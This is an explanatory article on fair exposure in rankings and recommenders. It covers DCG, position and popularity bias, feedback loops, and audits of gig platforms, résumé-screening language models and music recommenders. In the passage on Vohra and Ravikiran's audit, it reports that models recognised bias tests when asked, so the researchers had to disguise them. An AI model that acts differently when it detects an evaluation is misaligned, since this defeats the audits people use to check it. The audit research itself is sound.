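# Fair exposure for the people behind search results and recommendations

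## How a ranking divides attention among the people behind the items

A search engine ranks web pages, products or job candidates in answer to a query, while a recommender system ranks items without a query, using what a person has read, bought or played before. Most of these items have someone behind them who is affected by their rank, such as a job applicant whose profile a recruiter may not open, a musician, a journalist, a seller or a host with a flat to let. Researchers on fair exposure study how a system should divide attention among these people, and what it should do when its data reflect society's prejudices against some of them.

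The field calls the people behind the items providers, and those who search or receive recommendations users. The labels depend on a person's role at the time. When someone browses vacancies on a job site, the job seeker is a user and the employer is a provider. When a recruiter searches the same site for candidates, the recruiter is the user and the candidates are the providers. The term "provider" is also a simplification, because one item can have several people behind it. In their survey of the field, *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) point out that a single music track may involve a named artist, other musicians, songwriters, a producer and a record label, and that fairness may not mean the same thing to each of them.

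### From scores to a sorted list

The system gives each item that might meet the user's need a relevance score, which estimates how well the item would serve that user. It computes the score from relevance signals, which are the item's text, descriptive data such as genre or date, and earlier users' clicks, ratings, purchases or hires. Some recommenders ignore content and use only these records of past behavior. They find people whose past choices resemble the user's and suggest what those people chose. Finally, the system usually sorts the items by score, highest first.

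The theory behind that step is the Probability Ranking Principle, which holds that a system serves its users best when it lists items in decreasing order of their probability of being relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval), showed that the principle follows from certain assumptions and fails without them. Robertson thought its main weakness was that it considers each document independently. Two reports of the same event may each be very likely to interest a reader, but a reader who has read one has little use for the other. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a common fix, in which the system lowers the scores of items that resemble those it has already placed. A second reporter on the same story can then lose a place that their article would have earned on its own score.

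The principle dates from when the items were library documents, which have no stake in where they are ranked. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) ask whether it still suits rankings of people, products and opinions. They note that making a list more varied does not address this question, because the list still serves only the user and gives the items no claims of their own.

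To see in what sense sorting is best, one needs a measure of how good a list is. A widely used one is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, built on two observations. Highly relevant documents are worth more to a user than marginal ones, and a document further down the list is worth less because the user is less likely ever to reach it. DCG therefore adds up the relevance of the items in a list, after multiplying each by a weight that shrinks with its place. In the version now common:

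DCG = sum over places *j* of (relevance of the item in place *j*) × 1/log₂(1 + *j*)

The first place has a weight of 1, the third a half and the seventh a third. In the original version, Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided by the logarithm of the place number itself and left the first place without a discount. They wanted the weights to fall steadily, but more gently than if they had divided by the place number, because some users keep reading down the list. In their scheme, a document in place 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value.

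Sorting by relevance maximises DCG. Suppose a list places a less relevant item above a more relevant one. If their relevance scores are *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, and the weights of their places are *v* and *w*, with *v* the larger, then swapping the items raises DCG by (*a* − *b*)(*v* − *w*), which is positive. Only a sorted list leaves no such swap to make, though items with equal scores may stand in either order. The argument holds for any weights that decrease down the list, logarithmic or not. The more relevant item takes the higher place whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.5.

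### Position bias and exposure

The weights in DCG represent position bias, users' tendency to look at higher positions more than lower ones, whatever items the system puts there. In *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the research, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) describe users who read from the top and stop at the first satisfactory item, and who click more on higher items even when the lower ones are equally relevant. A ranking therefore not only informs users but also affects how much attention each provider gets.

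Exposure is the name for a provider's share of that attention. Singh and Joachims define it for an item *i* as

Exposure(*i*) = sum over places *j* of P(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the item appears in place *j*, and *v*(*j*) is the attention weight of that place, ideally the fraction of users who look at it. The formula needs probabilities because a system seldom shows everyone one fixed list. It personalises, it learns from new clicks, and it may shuffle results on purpose. An applicant who comes first in half of all searches and fourth in the other half has, with DCG's weights, an exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.72.

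For a list of a given length, the weights always add up to the same total, so one provider can gain exposure only if another loses it. Ekstrand and colleagues compare places in a ranking to what economists call rivalrous goods, where one person's use leaves less for others. Good search results are mostly not rivalrous for users, since one person getting a useful answer rarely makes another's answer less useful. Singh and Joachims cite a 2017 antitrust case, in which the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, as a dispute over the fair allocation of exposure.

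### Six applicants

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with a site that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. The men score slightly higher, and the site sorts by score.

| Place | Applicant | Relevance score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
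| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's weights add up to 2.13, for a mean exposure of 0.71. The women's add up to 1.17, for a mean of 0.39. The women therefore get 45% less exposure on average, while the two groups' mean relevance differs by 0.03.

The figure in the paper's text is 30%, but the paper's own weights do not produce it. The choice of logarithm cannot explain the discrepancy, because changing the base multiplies all six weights by the same number. Later in the paper, Singh and Joachims compare the two groups' exposure per unit of relevance, using relevance scores that are all 0.01 higher, and report a ratio of 1.75 in the men's favour. That ratio agrees with a shortfall of 45%, whereas a shortfall of 30% would give a ratio of about 1.4. The 30% may be the absolute gap between the two means, 0.32, rounded.

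Employers gain almost nothing from having the men on top. The sorted list has a DCG of 2.58. Putting the three women ahead of the three men would lower it to 2.55, or by about 1%, and reverse the gap in exposure. Singh and Joachims call the sorted outcome "winner-take-all" and think it reasonable to spread exposure more evenly in this case, for instance in proportion to relevance.

In a footnote, they also suggest a possible source of the 0.03. A score of 0.77 in their example means that 77% of the employers who run the search find the applicant relevant, so prejudice against women among just 3% of employers could account for the men's whole lead. They leave that problem outside the scope of their paper.

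Suppose 80 of every 100 employers would find a woman suitable judging only by her work, but three of those 80 will not consider women. Her score is then 0.77. Her latent relevance, meaning how well she would serve employers if prejudice played no part, is 0.80, the same as that of the man in first place. The same correction lifts the other two women to 0.79 and 0.78, so the two groups have matching scores. Sorting by the uncorrected scores turns the refusals of three employers in a hundred into a 45% loss of exposure before all hundred, including the 97 who have no objection to hiring women.

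Much of the dispute over fair exposure concerns the case that the footnote sets aside. That case is awkward because 0.77 is, in a way, the right number, since 77% of employers do find the applicant relevant. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world, such as a badly drawn sample. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it would be without discrimination. Better measurement helps with statistical bias but can leave societal bias unchanged. Later scores also draw on the clicks that today's list attracts, so the harm may compound.

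In Patro and colleagues' version of the example, four workers on a gig platform are equally relevant to an employer, but bias in the historical training data gives the two from a "blue" group scores of 0.92 and 0.91 and the two from a "red" group 0.90 and 0.89. Attention is 0.5 for the first place and halves with each step down. The two blue workers get a combined exposure of 0.75 and the two red workers 0.1875, a quarter as much.

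The disparity is much larger than for the six applicants mainly because the weights are steeper. With weights that halve at each place, the three women in the earlier example would get one eighth of the men's exposure, a shortfall of 87.5% instead of 45%. Neither figure measures what employers do on a real site. Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose a logarithm as a simple discount for evaluating search methods, and Patro and colleagues chose their weights to mimic a near-exponential fall in attention, which they take from earlier observations. Singh and Joachims point out that a site can estimate its own weights with an intervention experiment, changing what appears where and watching how users respond. Without such an experiment, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

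### Who suffers harm, and who compares with whom

Low exposure harms providers. Rankings can also treat users unfairly, for example when a music service models some listeners' tastes less well than others', or when a job site shows one group of job seekers worse-paid vacancies. Ekstrand and colleagues stress that users can do more about unfair treatment than providers can. Users come with a need and can often search again if the first results disappoint them, while providers have to wait for a suitable user and have little say over the ranking. A job applicant may never learn which employers' searches left her on the second page.

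Harm to either providers or users can also affect the other group. If a site under-exposes candidates from racial minorities, recruiters may come to believe that such candidates are rarer than they are. Users also have trouble finding work they would have liked when its provider is under-exposed. A service that serves a certain audience poorly discourages that audience from using it, which makes it harder for the providers who depend on that audience to reach anyone.

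A separate choice is whether to judge fairness between individuals or groups. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar providers, which in a ranking means similar exposure for similar relevance. Group fairness compares groups, usually by their average exposure. The groups may be those that discrimination law protects, such as women or ethnic minorities, but researchers also apply the idea to news sources, manufacturers or newly arrived artists.

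The ranking of the six applicants fails both tests. The man in third place scores only 0.02 lower than the man in first but gets half the exposure, which is much closer to what the woman just below him gets. Group averages hide this. Singh and Joachims found that the same steep drop remained among the men even after they made the two groups' exposure proportional to their relevance. Their framework can treat each person as a group of one, which turns group fairness into individual fairness. No single fixed list can achieve that, because two equally good applicants cannot both be first. The system can only alternate their positions, so its fairness has to be judged over many lists combined, an approach known as amortised fairness.

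Individual fairness has a more serious weakness in dealing with prejudice, because it depends on a sound measure of who is similar to whom. If the relevance scores reflect prejudice, a rule that gives equal exposure for equal scores will reproduce it, and the woman whose latent relevance is 0.80 will get the exposure due to a score of 0.77.

### Where a remedy can act

There are three kinds of remedy. The first aims to remove prejudice from the relevance scores, and the system then sorts by them as before. The second adds a representation constraint, a rule that the first *k* places must include at least a set number of items from a given group. The third changes the system's objective to include how exposure is distributed among providers as well as value to users. Some critics reject all three and would rank by relevance alone.

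## How prejudice gets into relevance scores and grows there

The Probability Ranking Principle takes relevance scores as given and, according to *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023), assumes that relevance is unbiased and consistent. Many methods for fair exposure rely on the same scores, using relevance as a proxy for how much exposure a provider deserves. But systems infer relevance from clicks, ratings, hires and text, and the people who produced these did not always treat every group alike.

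### Clicks, ratings and hires

Prejudice enters relevance scores most directly through users' choices, as with the three employers in a hundred whose refusals cut a woman's score from 0.80 to 0.77. The site can compute the lower score without any information about gender.

Past hires can have the same effect. Suppose recruiters hired 30 of every 100 men with certain qualifications, but only 24 of every 100 women with the same qualifications. A model that learns to predict hiring, and can tell the two groups apart, will score the men at 0.30 and the women at 0.24, and both scores will be accurate predictions of what recruiters do.

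Ratings also reflect prejudice too mild to make customers refuse a worker. A satisfied customer may give four stars for a job that would have earned someone else five. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* describes a study of nearly 70,000 ratings on a gig-work platform, where white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Seven in every hundred customers taking off one star would produce that gap. The platform tied workers' share of the revenue from later jobs to their average rating. As a result, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned, according to the Rotman School of Management, where one of the researchers works. A site that ranked workers by the same average would place them lower for the fraction of a star they had lost.

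How much prejudice gets into ratings depends partly on what the site asks. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that the racial disparity disappeared when the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down. The researchers think the simpler question made customers focus on whether the worker had done the job well. But a coarser scale could also hide a small real difference in the quality of the work, so the disparity's disappearance does not prove prejudice by itself. The researchers' online experiments are stronger evidence, because customers who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale.

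### Thin histories

A system learns nothing from choices that users had no chance to make. Ekstrand and colleagues compare this to lending. A bank that sees repayments only on the loans it grants can discover that it trusted the wrong borrower, but never that it turned away a good one. In Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, the same problem appears as a formula for the feedback that a system records about an item *d*:

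recorded click(*d*) = true interest(*d*) if the user looked at *d*, and 0 otherwise

A zero can therefore mean that the user saw the item and did not want it, or that the user never saw it, and the system usually cannot observe which. Ormosi and Savani (2022) make the same point about streaming in *The impact of recommender systems on competition between music companies*, a submission to the UK's competition authority. A recommender that relies only on listening histories has no grounds for suggesting a song that nobody has played, and they cite Spotify's estimate that about 20% of its songs have never had a listener.

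A short history can lower a score even when the system makes no mistake about who saw what. Suppose two artists each please 60% of the people who hear them, but one has had 1,000 listeners and the other, a woman, has had only 10 because radio stations used to play few women. To guard against flukes, the site adds ten imaginary listeners to each artist's count, three of whom liked the music. The first artist then scores 603/1,010, or 0.60, and the second scores 9/20, or 0.45. Her score is a quarter lower because of past exclusion, even though no current listener is prejudiced and the caution about small samples is sensible.

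A model also has less data to learn from when a group is small. Ekstrand and colleagues note that simple models tend to predict more accurately for the majority. A model trained on few successful women engineers may not learn what distinguishes the best of them, and will then score these women closer to the average.

### Features that stand in for a group

Deleting gender and race from the data may not keep prejudice out of the scores, because other details can reveal them. In the hiring example, a model with no trace of gender would score everyone at 0.27 if there were equal numbers of men and women. But some applicants will have attended a women's college or played in a women's football team. If recruiters hired fewer people with such entries on their résumés, the model can learn to mark the entries down, and these women's scores will fall back towards 0.24. Ekstrand and colleagues count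 the failure of this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", among the important early results on algorithmic fairness.

Other features reflect discrimination that happened long before anyone applied for the job. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of American housing policy, which kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods open to them had less investment in schools and other amenities, and their children often received a worse education. A hiring model that gives weight to educational attainment will score many of those children lower as adults. Their education records may be accurate, but lower attainment doesn't necessarily mean they are less able to do the job.

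### The text from which language models learn

A language model can carry societal bias before it has processed any clicks from the site that uses it. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Walsh, in a summary for the University of California, adds that the distortion was greatest in high-status, well-paid occupations.

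The team then had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, about 17,300 for each gender, and score them from 1 to 100. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that the women's résumés showed younger, less experienced candidates and got lower scores. Walsh gives the age gap as 1.6 years. The model probably learned to associate women's names with shorter careers from pictures and text that make working women look young, and then gave lower scores for inexperience.

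However, ChatGPT was scoring careers it had invented, so the result doesn't show whether it would score a real woman below a man with the same experience on his résumé. The risk is clearest when a system has to fill gaps, for instance by guessing an applicant's seniority from a name and a job title.

### Sorting enlarges small gaps

Prejudice may lower a score only slightly by any of these paths, but it does the most harm where candidates are closely matched. The woman whose latent relevance is 0.80 but whose score is 0.77 keeps first place and loses nothing if the next applicant scores 0.70. If one rival scores 0.78, she drops to second and loses 37% of her exposure, using DCG's weights. If two rivals score between 0.77 and 0.80, she drops to third and loses half.

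Sorting has this effect on any small difference, even when nobody is prejudiced and every score is accurate. Morik and colleagues imagine a news site with ten articles from right-leaning sources and ten from left-leaning ones. In their example, 51% of readers want only the right-leaning articles and 49% want only the left-leaning ones. If the site sorted by these exact shares, all ten right-leaning articles would be on top. With DCG's weights, the right-leaning articles would get 65% of the exposure and the left-leaning ones 35%.

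### Two artists and a feedback loop

The scores in that example stay fixed, but on most sites they change as users respond, and the ranking affects those responses. Morik and colleagues describe a simple case in which a site shows its articles to the first reader in random order, counts how many people read each one, and sorts by these counts for each new reader. Articles that happen to get early reads move up, where more people find them, so the counts never come to reflect the share of readers who want each article, no matter how many readers come.

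Suppose two artists appeal equally to listeners, and a music site ranks the one with more clicks first. Every listener looks at the first place and 63% look at the second. Both artists have the same chance of getting a click from a listener who looks at them. The leader then gets 100 clicks for every 63 the other artist gets, or 61% of the total.

Luck decides who leads at first. The lead soon becomes hard to reverse, because each new click is more likely to go to the artist in front. An artist *d* clicks behind has a probability of 0.63 to the power *d* of ever catching up, which is 63% from one click behind, 10% from five and 1% from ten. Eventually one artist stays on top for good, and the click count makes that artist look 59% more appealing than an equal.

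Now suppose B is a woman, and 10% of the listeners who would otherwise click on her refuse because of prejudice. When A is ranked above her, she gets 0.63 × 0.9 = 0.567 clicks for every click A gets, and A's share of the clicks rises to 1/1.567, or 64%.

| Situation | A's share of clicks | B's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, no prejudice | 50% | 50% |
| Equal attention, 10% refuse B | 53% | 47% |
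| A in first place, no prejudice | 61% | 39% |
| A in first place, 10% refuse B | 64% | 36% |
| B in first place, 10% refuse B | 41% | 59% |

The last row shows that B can still win if she gets ahead early, but prejudice makes that less likely. If both artists start with no clicks and the site breaks ties at random, she takes a permanent lead in 38% of cases, compared with 50% without prejudice. Her share of clicks averages 45% over both outcomes, compared with 47% if listeners gave equal attention to both places. In this example, the loop adds only a little to her average loss but has a much larger effect on the spread of results, leaving her with either 36% or 59% of clicks.

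The loop can also continue after the prejudice ends. Suppose A has 1,000 clicks and B has 567 when every listener gives up the prejudice. A still ranks first and gets 61% of new clicks, so its lead in clicks keeps growing. Ormosi and Savani worry that a platform could use the same effect by ranking its own products first for a short time and then stopping. They argue that feedback would preserve and enlarge the initial advantage, and that proving misconduct afterwards might be impossible.

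Unlike this site, real sites personalise their lists, may give old clicks less weight, and sometimes promote newcomers on purpose. Any of these could let B recover. But Patro and colleagues point out that users may choose an item because they can see that others chose it, and that a small provider without early exposure may not survive long enough to benefit from a later correction. According to *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025), popular creators can keep extending their lead even on platforms that encourage more diverse recommendations, such as new content.

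### Position bias, popularity bias and societal bias

Position bias and societal bias are two of three biases that can leave B with too few clicks, and a remedy for one may not correct the others. Position bias depends on where an artist is ranked, so if the site swaps the two artists, A loses 37% of the attention. Societal bias costs B a tenth of her clicks in either position. When she is second, her click rate is 0.567, which is 0.433 below A's. Position accounts for 0.37 of that gap and prejudice for only 0.063. A system that has the attention weights can divide her rate by 0.63, but this raises it only to 0.9, and the system treats the remaining shortfall as a real lack of appeal.

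Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to suggest popular items even when a less popular one would suit the user better. It can arise without any prejudice, and even if users paid equal attention to every position in the ranking, because a recommender that compares listening histories has more data on a hit than on an obscure song. Ormosi and Savani add that some music may be popular because it is better, and that there is no obvious way to separate deserved popularity from the rest.

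Popularity bias and societal bias can reinforce each other. If prejudice keeps a group of artists unpopular, a recommender that favours popular artists will make their position worse. But the two biases do not always affect the same people. A rule that promotes obscure artists helps an unknown man from a well-represented group and may reduce a famous woman's exposure. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that many researchers equate reducing popularity bias with improving fairness, and objects that this is right only for some ideas of fairness. It might be right, for example, where artists are less popular because society gave their group fewer chances to reach an audience.

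### What language-model recommenders add

Some recommenders now use language models to describe users and items, reorder a list of candidates or write the recommendations. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the resulting fairness problems by source: social attributes such as gender, associations in the pretraining text, skewed records of user behaviour, and design choices such as the prompt.

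*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports that off-the-shelf language models show less popularity bias than conventional recommenders, which could help little-known providers. These models can also assess a new item from its description, before anyone has clicked on it. However, several studies found that fine-tuning a model on recommendation data makes its popularity bias worse, so a site that trains its model on past clicks may lose some of this advantage.

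Language models also introduce their own distortions. Their rankings can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the candidates, with those near the beginning often doing better. Researchers call this position bias too, although it arises in the model rather than in users' attention. If a site lists candidates in the order of an older ranking, the new ranking could keep some of the old one's skew.

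Another distortion, source bias, favours machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) traces the term to work by Dai and colleagues, who found that neural-network search models ranked machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. One hypothesis is that predictable wording raises a passage's relevance score in these models. A journalist could rank below a rival who reported the same facts but had a language model rewrite the article.

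Researchers have studied prejudice against providers much less. Ma and colleagues' classification of the research lists social bias on the item side as "Rarely studied explicitly". They attribute the gap to missing data, since researchers seldom know the gender or race of the people behind the items.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. They asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to pick ten posts at a time from pools of a hundred. Even when the models saw only the text, their choices differed by group. The share of posts by people aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rejected ones. For Black people, the share was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower across the three models.

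A topic can act as a proxy for a group, as it does with age. The models strongly favoured posts about news and social concerns, which made up 49% of the posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by authors under 25. Some users may share this preference, which is not a prejudice against young people. Adjusting for the features that Pagan and colleagues measured, such as topic, length and tone, reduced the group differences by a median of only about a third. After this adjustment, the shortfall for Black authors remained statistically significant with only one of the three models.

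When the models were also given likes, reposts and follower counts, most of the differences grew, although older authors lost part of their advantage. The average number of likes on a chosen post rose from 2.8 to 7.8, so the attention authors had already received helped them get more. Then adding each author's race, gender, age and other survey answers to the prompt changed the selection comparatively little.

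## What has been measured for job applicants, artists and journalists

Researchers measure exposure mainly in two ways. Some collect the lists that a live site shows and check whether providers with similar records get similar positions. These lists reflect everything that affects rank on the site, including past clicks, but the cause of a gap usually remains uncertain. Others give a model items that are identical except for a detail such as the provider's name. This can identify the cause, but it seldom uses the ranking that employers or listeners actually see.

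### Gig workers

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues studied worker profiles from TaskRabbit, where customers hire people for chores such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr, where customers buy online work such as logo design. In late 2015 they collected all 3,707 TaskRabbit profiles, from 30 US cities, and 9,788 Fiverr profiles from nine types of work. Workers did not state their gender or race, so the team asked people to judge both from the photos. These judgements may be wrong about a worker, but they are probably close to what customers see. The judgements covered 88% of the TaskRabbit workers but only 44% of the Fiverr workers, because many Fiverr workers had no photo of a person.

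On TaskRabbit, White women had 10% fewer reviews than White men with similar experience. Black workers' ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below White workers' 0.98. TaskRabbit's customers rated workers with a thumbs up or down. That scale removed the racial gap on another gig platform, but a simpler scale may not always be enough. On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than White workers and a median rating of 4.6 stars instead of 4.8. This comparison did not adjust for the number of jobs completed, so part of the 38% may reflect fewer sales.

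The team also searched TaskRabbit in its ten largest cities and compared the places of workers with similar ratings, numbers of reviews, completed tasks, time on the site and recent activity. White women and Black men ranked lower than White men, while Black women and Asian workers ranked higher. The pattern varied by city. According to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*, White men averaged place 6.5 out of 15 and Black men 7.4. If every worker were at their group's average place, Black men would get 5% less exposure than White men with DCG's weights, or 46% less with weights that halve at each place.

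Hannák and colleagues could not test the cause of the gap. They suspect that the site ranked workers partly by customers' behaviour, such as ratings and clicks, and so passed on the customers' bias. Their comparison adjusted for ratings, so it leaves out any places Black men lost in the ranking because customers had rated them lower. But it did not adjust for price, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

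On Fiverr, the team found no link between rank and gender or race, even though customers' feedback differed by race. But they also found no link between rank and ratings or anything else they had recorded, so their analysis is weak evidence that the ranking is fair. Both sites may also have changed their methods since 2015. The data do not show whether workers lost jobs because they ranked lower. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) examined that question with 1,079 people acting as employers.

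### Language models that read résumés

Audits of language models copy an older type of field experiment, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. In one large American experiment of this type, with about 83,000 applications to 108 firms, applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names.

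An early audit of language models found a bias in the same direction. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They added names to 554 résumés and ranked them by similarity to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, losing to another group in up to 100% of tests. These percentages measure how often a significant difference appeared, not how many places anyone lost in the ranking.

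The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. White names are more common in models' training text, and matching names for frequency in a different way could reverse which race came out ahead in most tests. The models may have responded partly to how familiar a name was, as well as to the race it suggested.

Later audits mostly found smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to call an applicant for a first interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically White or Black. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, approved applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while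 ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the pairs. In the rest, it said yes to only the White applicant 953 times and to only the Black applicant 443 times. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models after the initial training on text. That is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

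The 2025 audits did not all find bias in the same direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 361,000 résumés by An and colleagues, in which an OpenAI model scored women higher but Black men lower. It also cites Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates when the prompts included realistic details about the employer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Gemini model marked down a weak résumé under both men's and women's names, and a Claude model marked up a strong one under both. A named résumé can therefore score differently from its nameless copy because it has any name at all.

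Results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. However, the male versions also described the applicant with words such as "decisive", and the female versions with words such as "empathetic". When the team gave both versions otherwise the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A model that estimates higher salaries for men does not necessarily rank them higher in a list.

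Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) is the most relevant recent audit for exposure because it included rankings. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the name. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models take special care over race. When asked, the models usually recognised these lists as tests of bias.

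To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by giving the models applications of varying quality and rotating the names so that each group had the strong and weak applications equally often. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons. In hiring, a larger follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. A penalty of that size would reduce a candidate's exposure by roughly 1% to 3% under DCG's weights. Candidates gained more, about 0.11 places, from appearing first in the prompt. But names were the only sign of race or gender, and each of the three fields had only 12 basic applications.

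Two equally good applicants may also be ranked differently because of their names, even when the average gap between groups is near zero. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts much the same but sometimes altered the models' praise and criticism, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring step, these variations made decisions less stable without consistently helping one group.

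None of these audits covers a live job site's full ranking, with its records of past clicks and hires. Wilson and Caliskan noted in 2024 that most commercial screening tools were closed to outside researchers. Because the audits use matched résumés, they also don't measure any disadvantage that shows in the résumé itself, such as a shorter career.

### Musicians and book authors

In music, recommendation lists may include few women because the catalogue does. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, used listening records from the music site Last.fm. In the larger of their two datasets, women made up 23% of the 64,745 solo artists whose gender the researchers could find. A standard recommender, trained on the records of about 112,000 listeners, gave women 25.4% of the places in its top-ten lists, almost exactly their 25.3% share of past listening.

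Women's positions look much worse. On average, the first woman appeared at place 7.8 and the first man at 1.6, where place 1 is the top of the list. In random lists, the averages were 4.3 for women and 1.3 for men. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the recommender did not give women and men balanced exposure.

However, these averages also depend on how women are spread across listeners' lists. Suppose half the listeners get lists with 10% women and half get lists with 40%, all in random order. Women have 25% of the places overall, and no list favours men over women of equal appeal. But the first woman appears at place 6.3 on average, compared with place 4 if every list had 25% women. The first man's position suggests that women were also unevenly spread across lists on Last.fm. If the recommender had only pushed women down, the first man would have appeared earlier than in a random list,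 but he appeared later. Some lists must have started with several women. Differences in taste therefore explain at least part of the gap, and the averages are not enough to tell whether the recommender also ranked women lower within each list.

A group's share is also a poor measure of how many of its members benefit. When the team recommended the most popular tracks to everyone, only 130 different tracks by women filled two-thirds of the top 100 places. The standard recommender gave women 29% of the places but spread them over 18,825 tracks.

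Ferraro and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop over 20 rounds. In each round, listeners played all ten recommended artists, and the recommender learned from the new records. The nine musicians the team had interviewed, seven of them men, all supported promoting women's music, but most opposed steering listeners towards particular genres. So the team tried moving every man down the list by a fixed number of places. A shift of seven places raised women's share by almost two points and lowered a scaled version of DCG by 4.9% on average. A shift of 20 places raised women's share by more than six points and lowered the DCG score by 15%.

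The simulation gives more evidence about this remedy than about the loop. Ferraro and colleagues give no figure for how far women's share would have drifted without the shift. Their simulated listeners also played all ten artists regardless of position, so an artist lost no plays by being ranked tenth instead of first. In a later simulation, described in *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer compared different assumptions about how listeners choose and found that these affected gender fairness over time less than the re-ranking method did.

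Other experiments suggest that recommenders can pass on or strengthen whatever imbalance the listening data contain, even without a rule against women. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues, 2020) found that several recommenders passed on the existing preference for men. When the team simulated listeners who strongly preferred women, the recommendations exaggerated that preference.

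Ranking had a clearer effect on artists from small countries. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) simulated feedback loops with Last.fm data and found that most recommenders reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country. Listeners in countries with little music in the data, such as Finland, lost the most local music in the long run.

Ferraro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ekstrand, Kluver and others, which found that book recommendation algorithms differed in the gender balance of the authors they suggested. If the algorithms learn from the same readers' ratings, the supply of books cannot explain this difference, so the choice of algorithm must also matter.

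Human editors also compile some playlists on streaming services. *Playlisting Favorites*, by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, tested whether Spotify's editors ranked new songs by women too low. If they had, songs by women should later have done better than songs by men from the same place on the list. The study found no such bias. This kind of test is more informative than counting women on a playlist, because it accounts for how many songs women release and how well they do. But it measures success by how listeners respond, so it would miss a prejudice that editors and listeners share.

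### Journalists and people who post

There is little direct evidence on journalists, partly because of the gap in data on providers' gender and race that Ma and colleagues described. Counting how often a search engine shows each news outlet does not fill that gap, because a newspaper that appears often may still give its women or minority reporters few prominent stories.

Studies of social media posts come closest. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pick the top ten posts from pools of 100. The posts came from X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky and Reddit, and the models saw only the text. The study tested six instructions, such as choosing the most informative or most engaging posts. For the X posts, two other language models inferred each author's gender and politics from their profile and posts.

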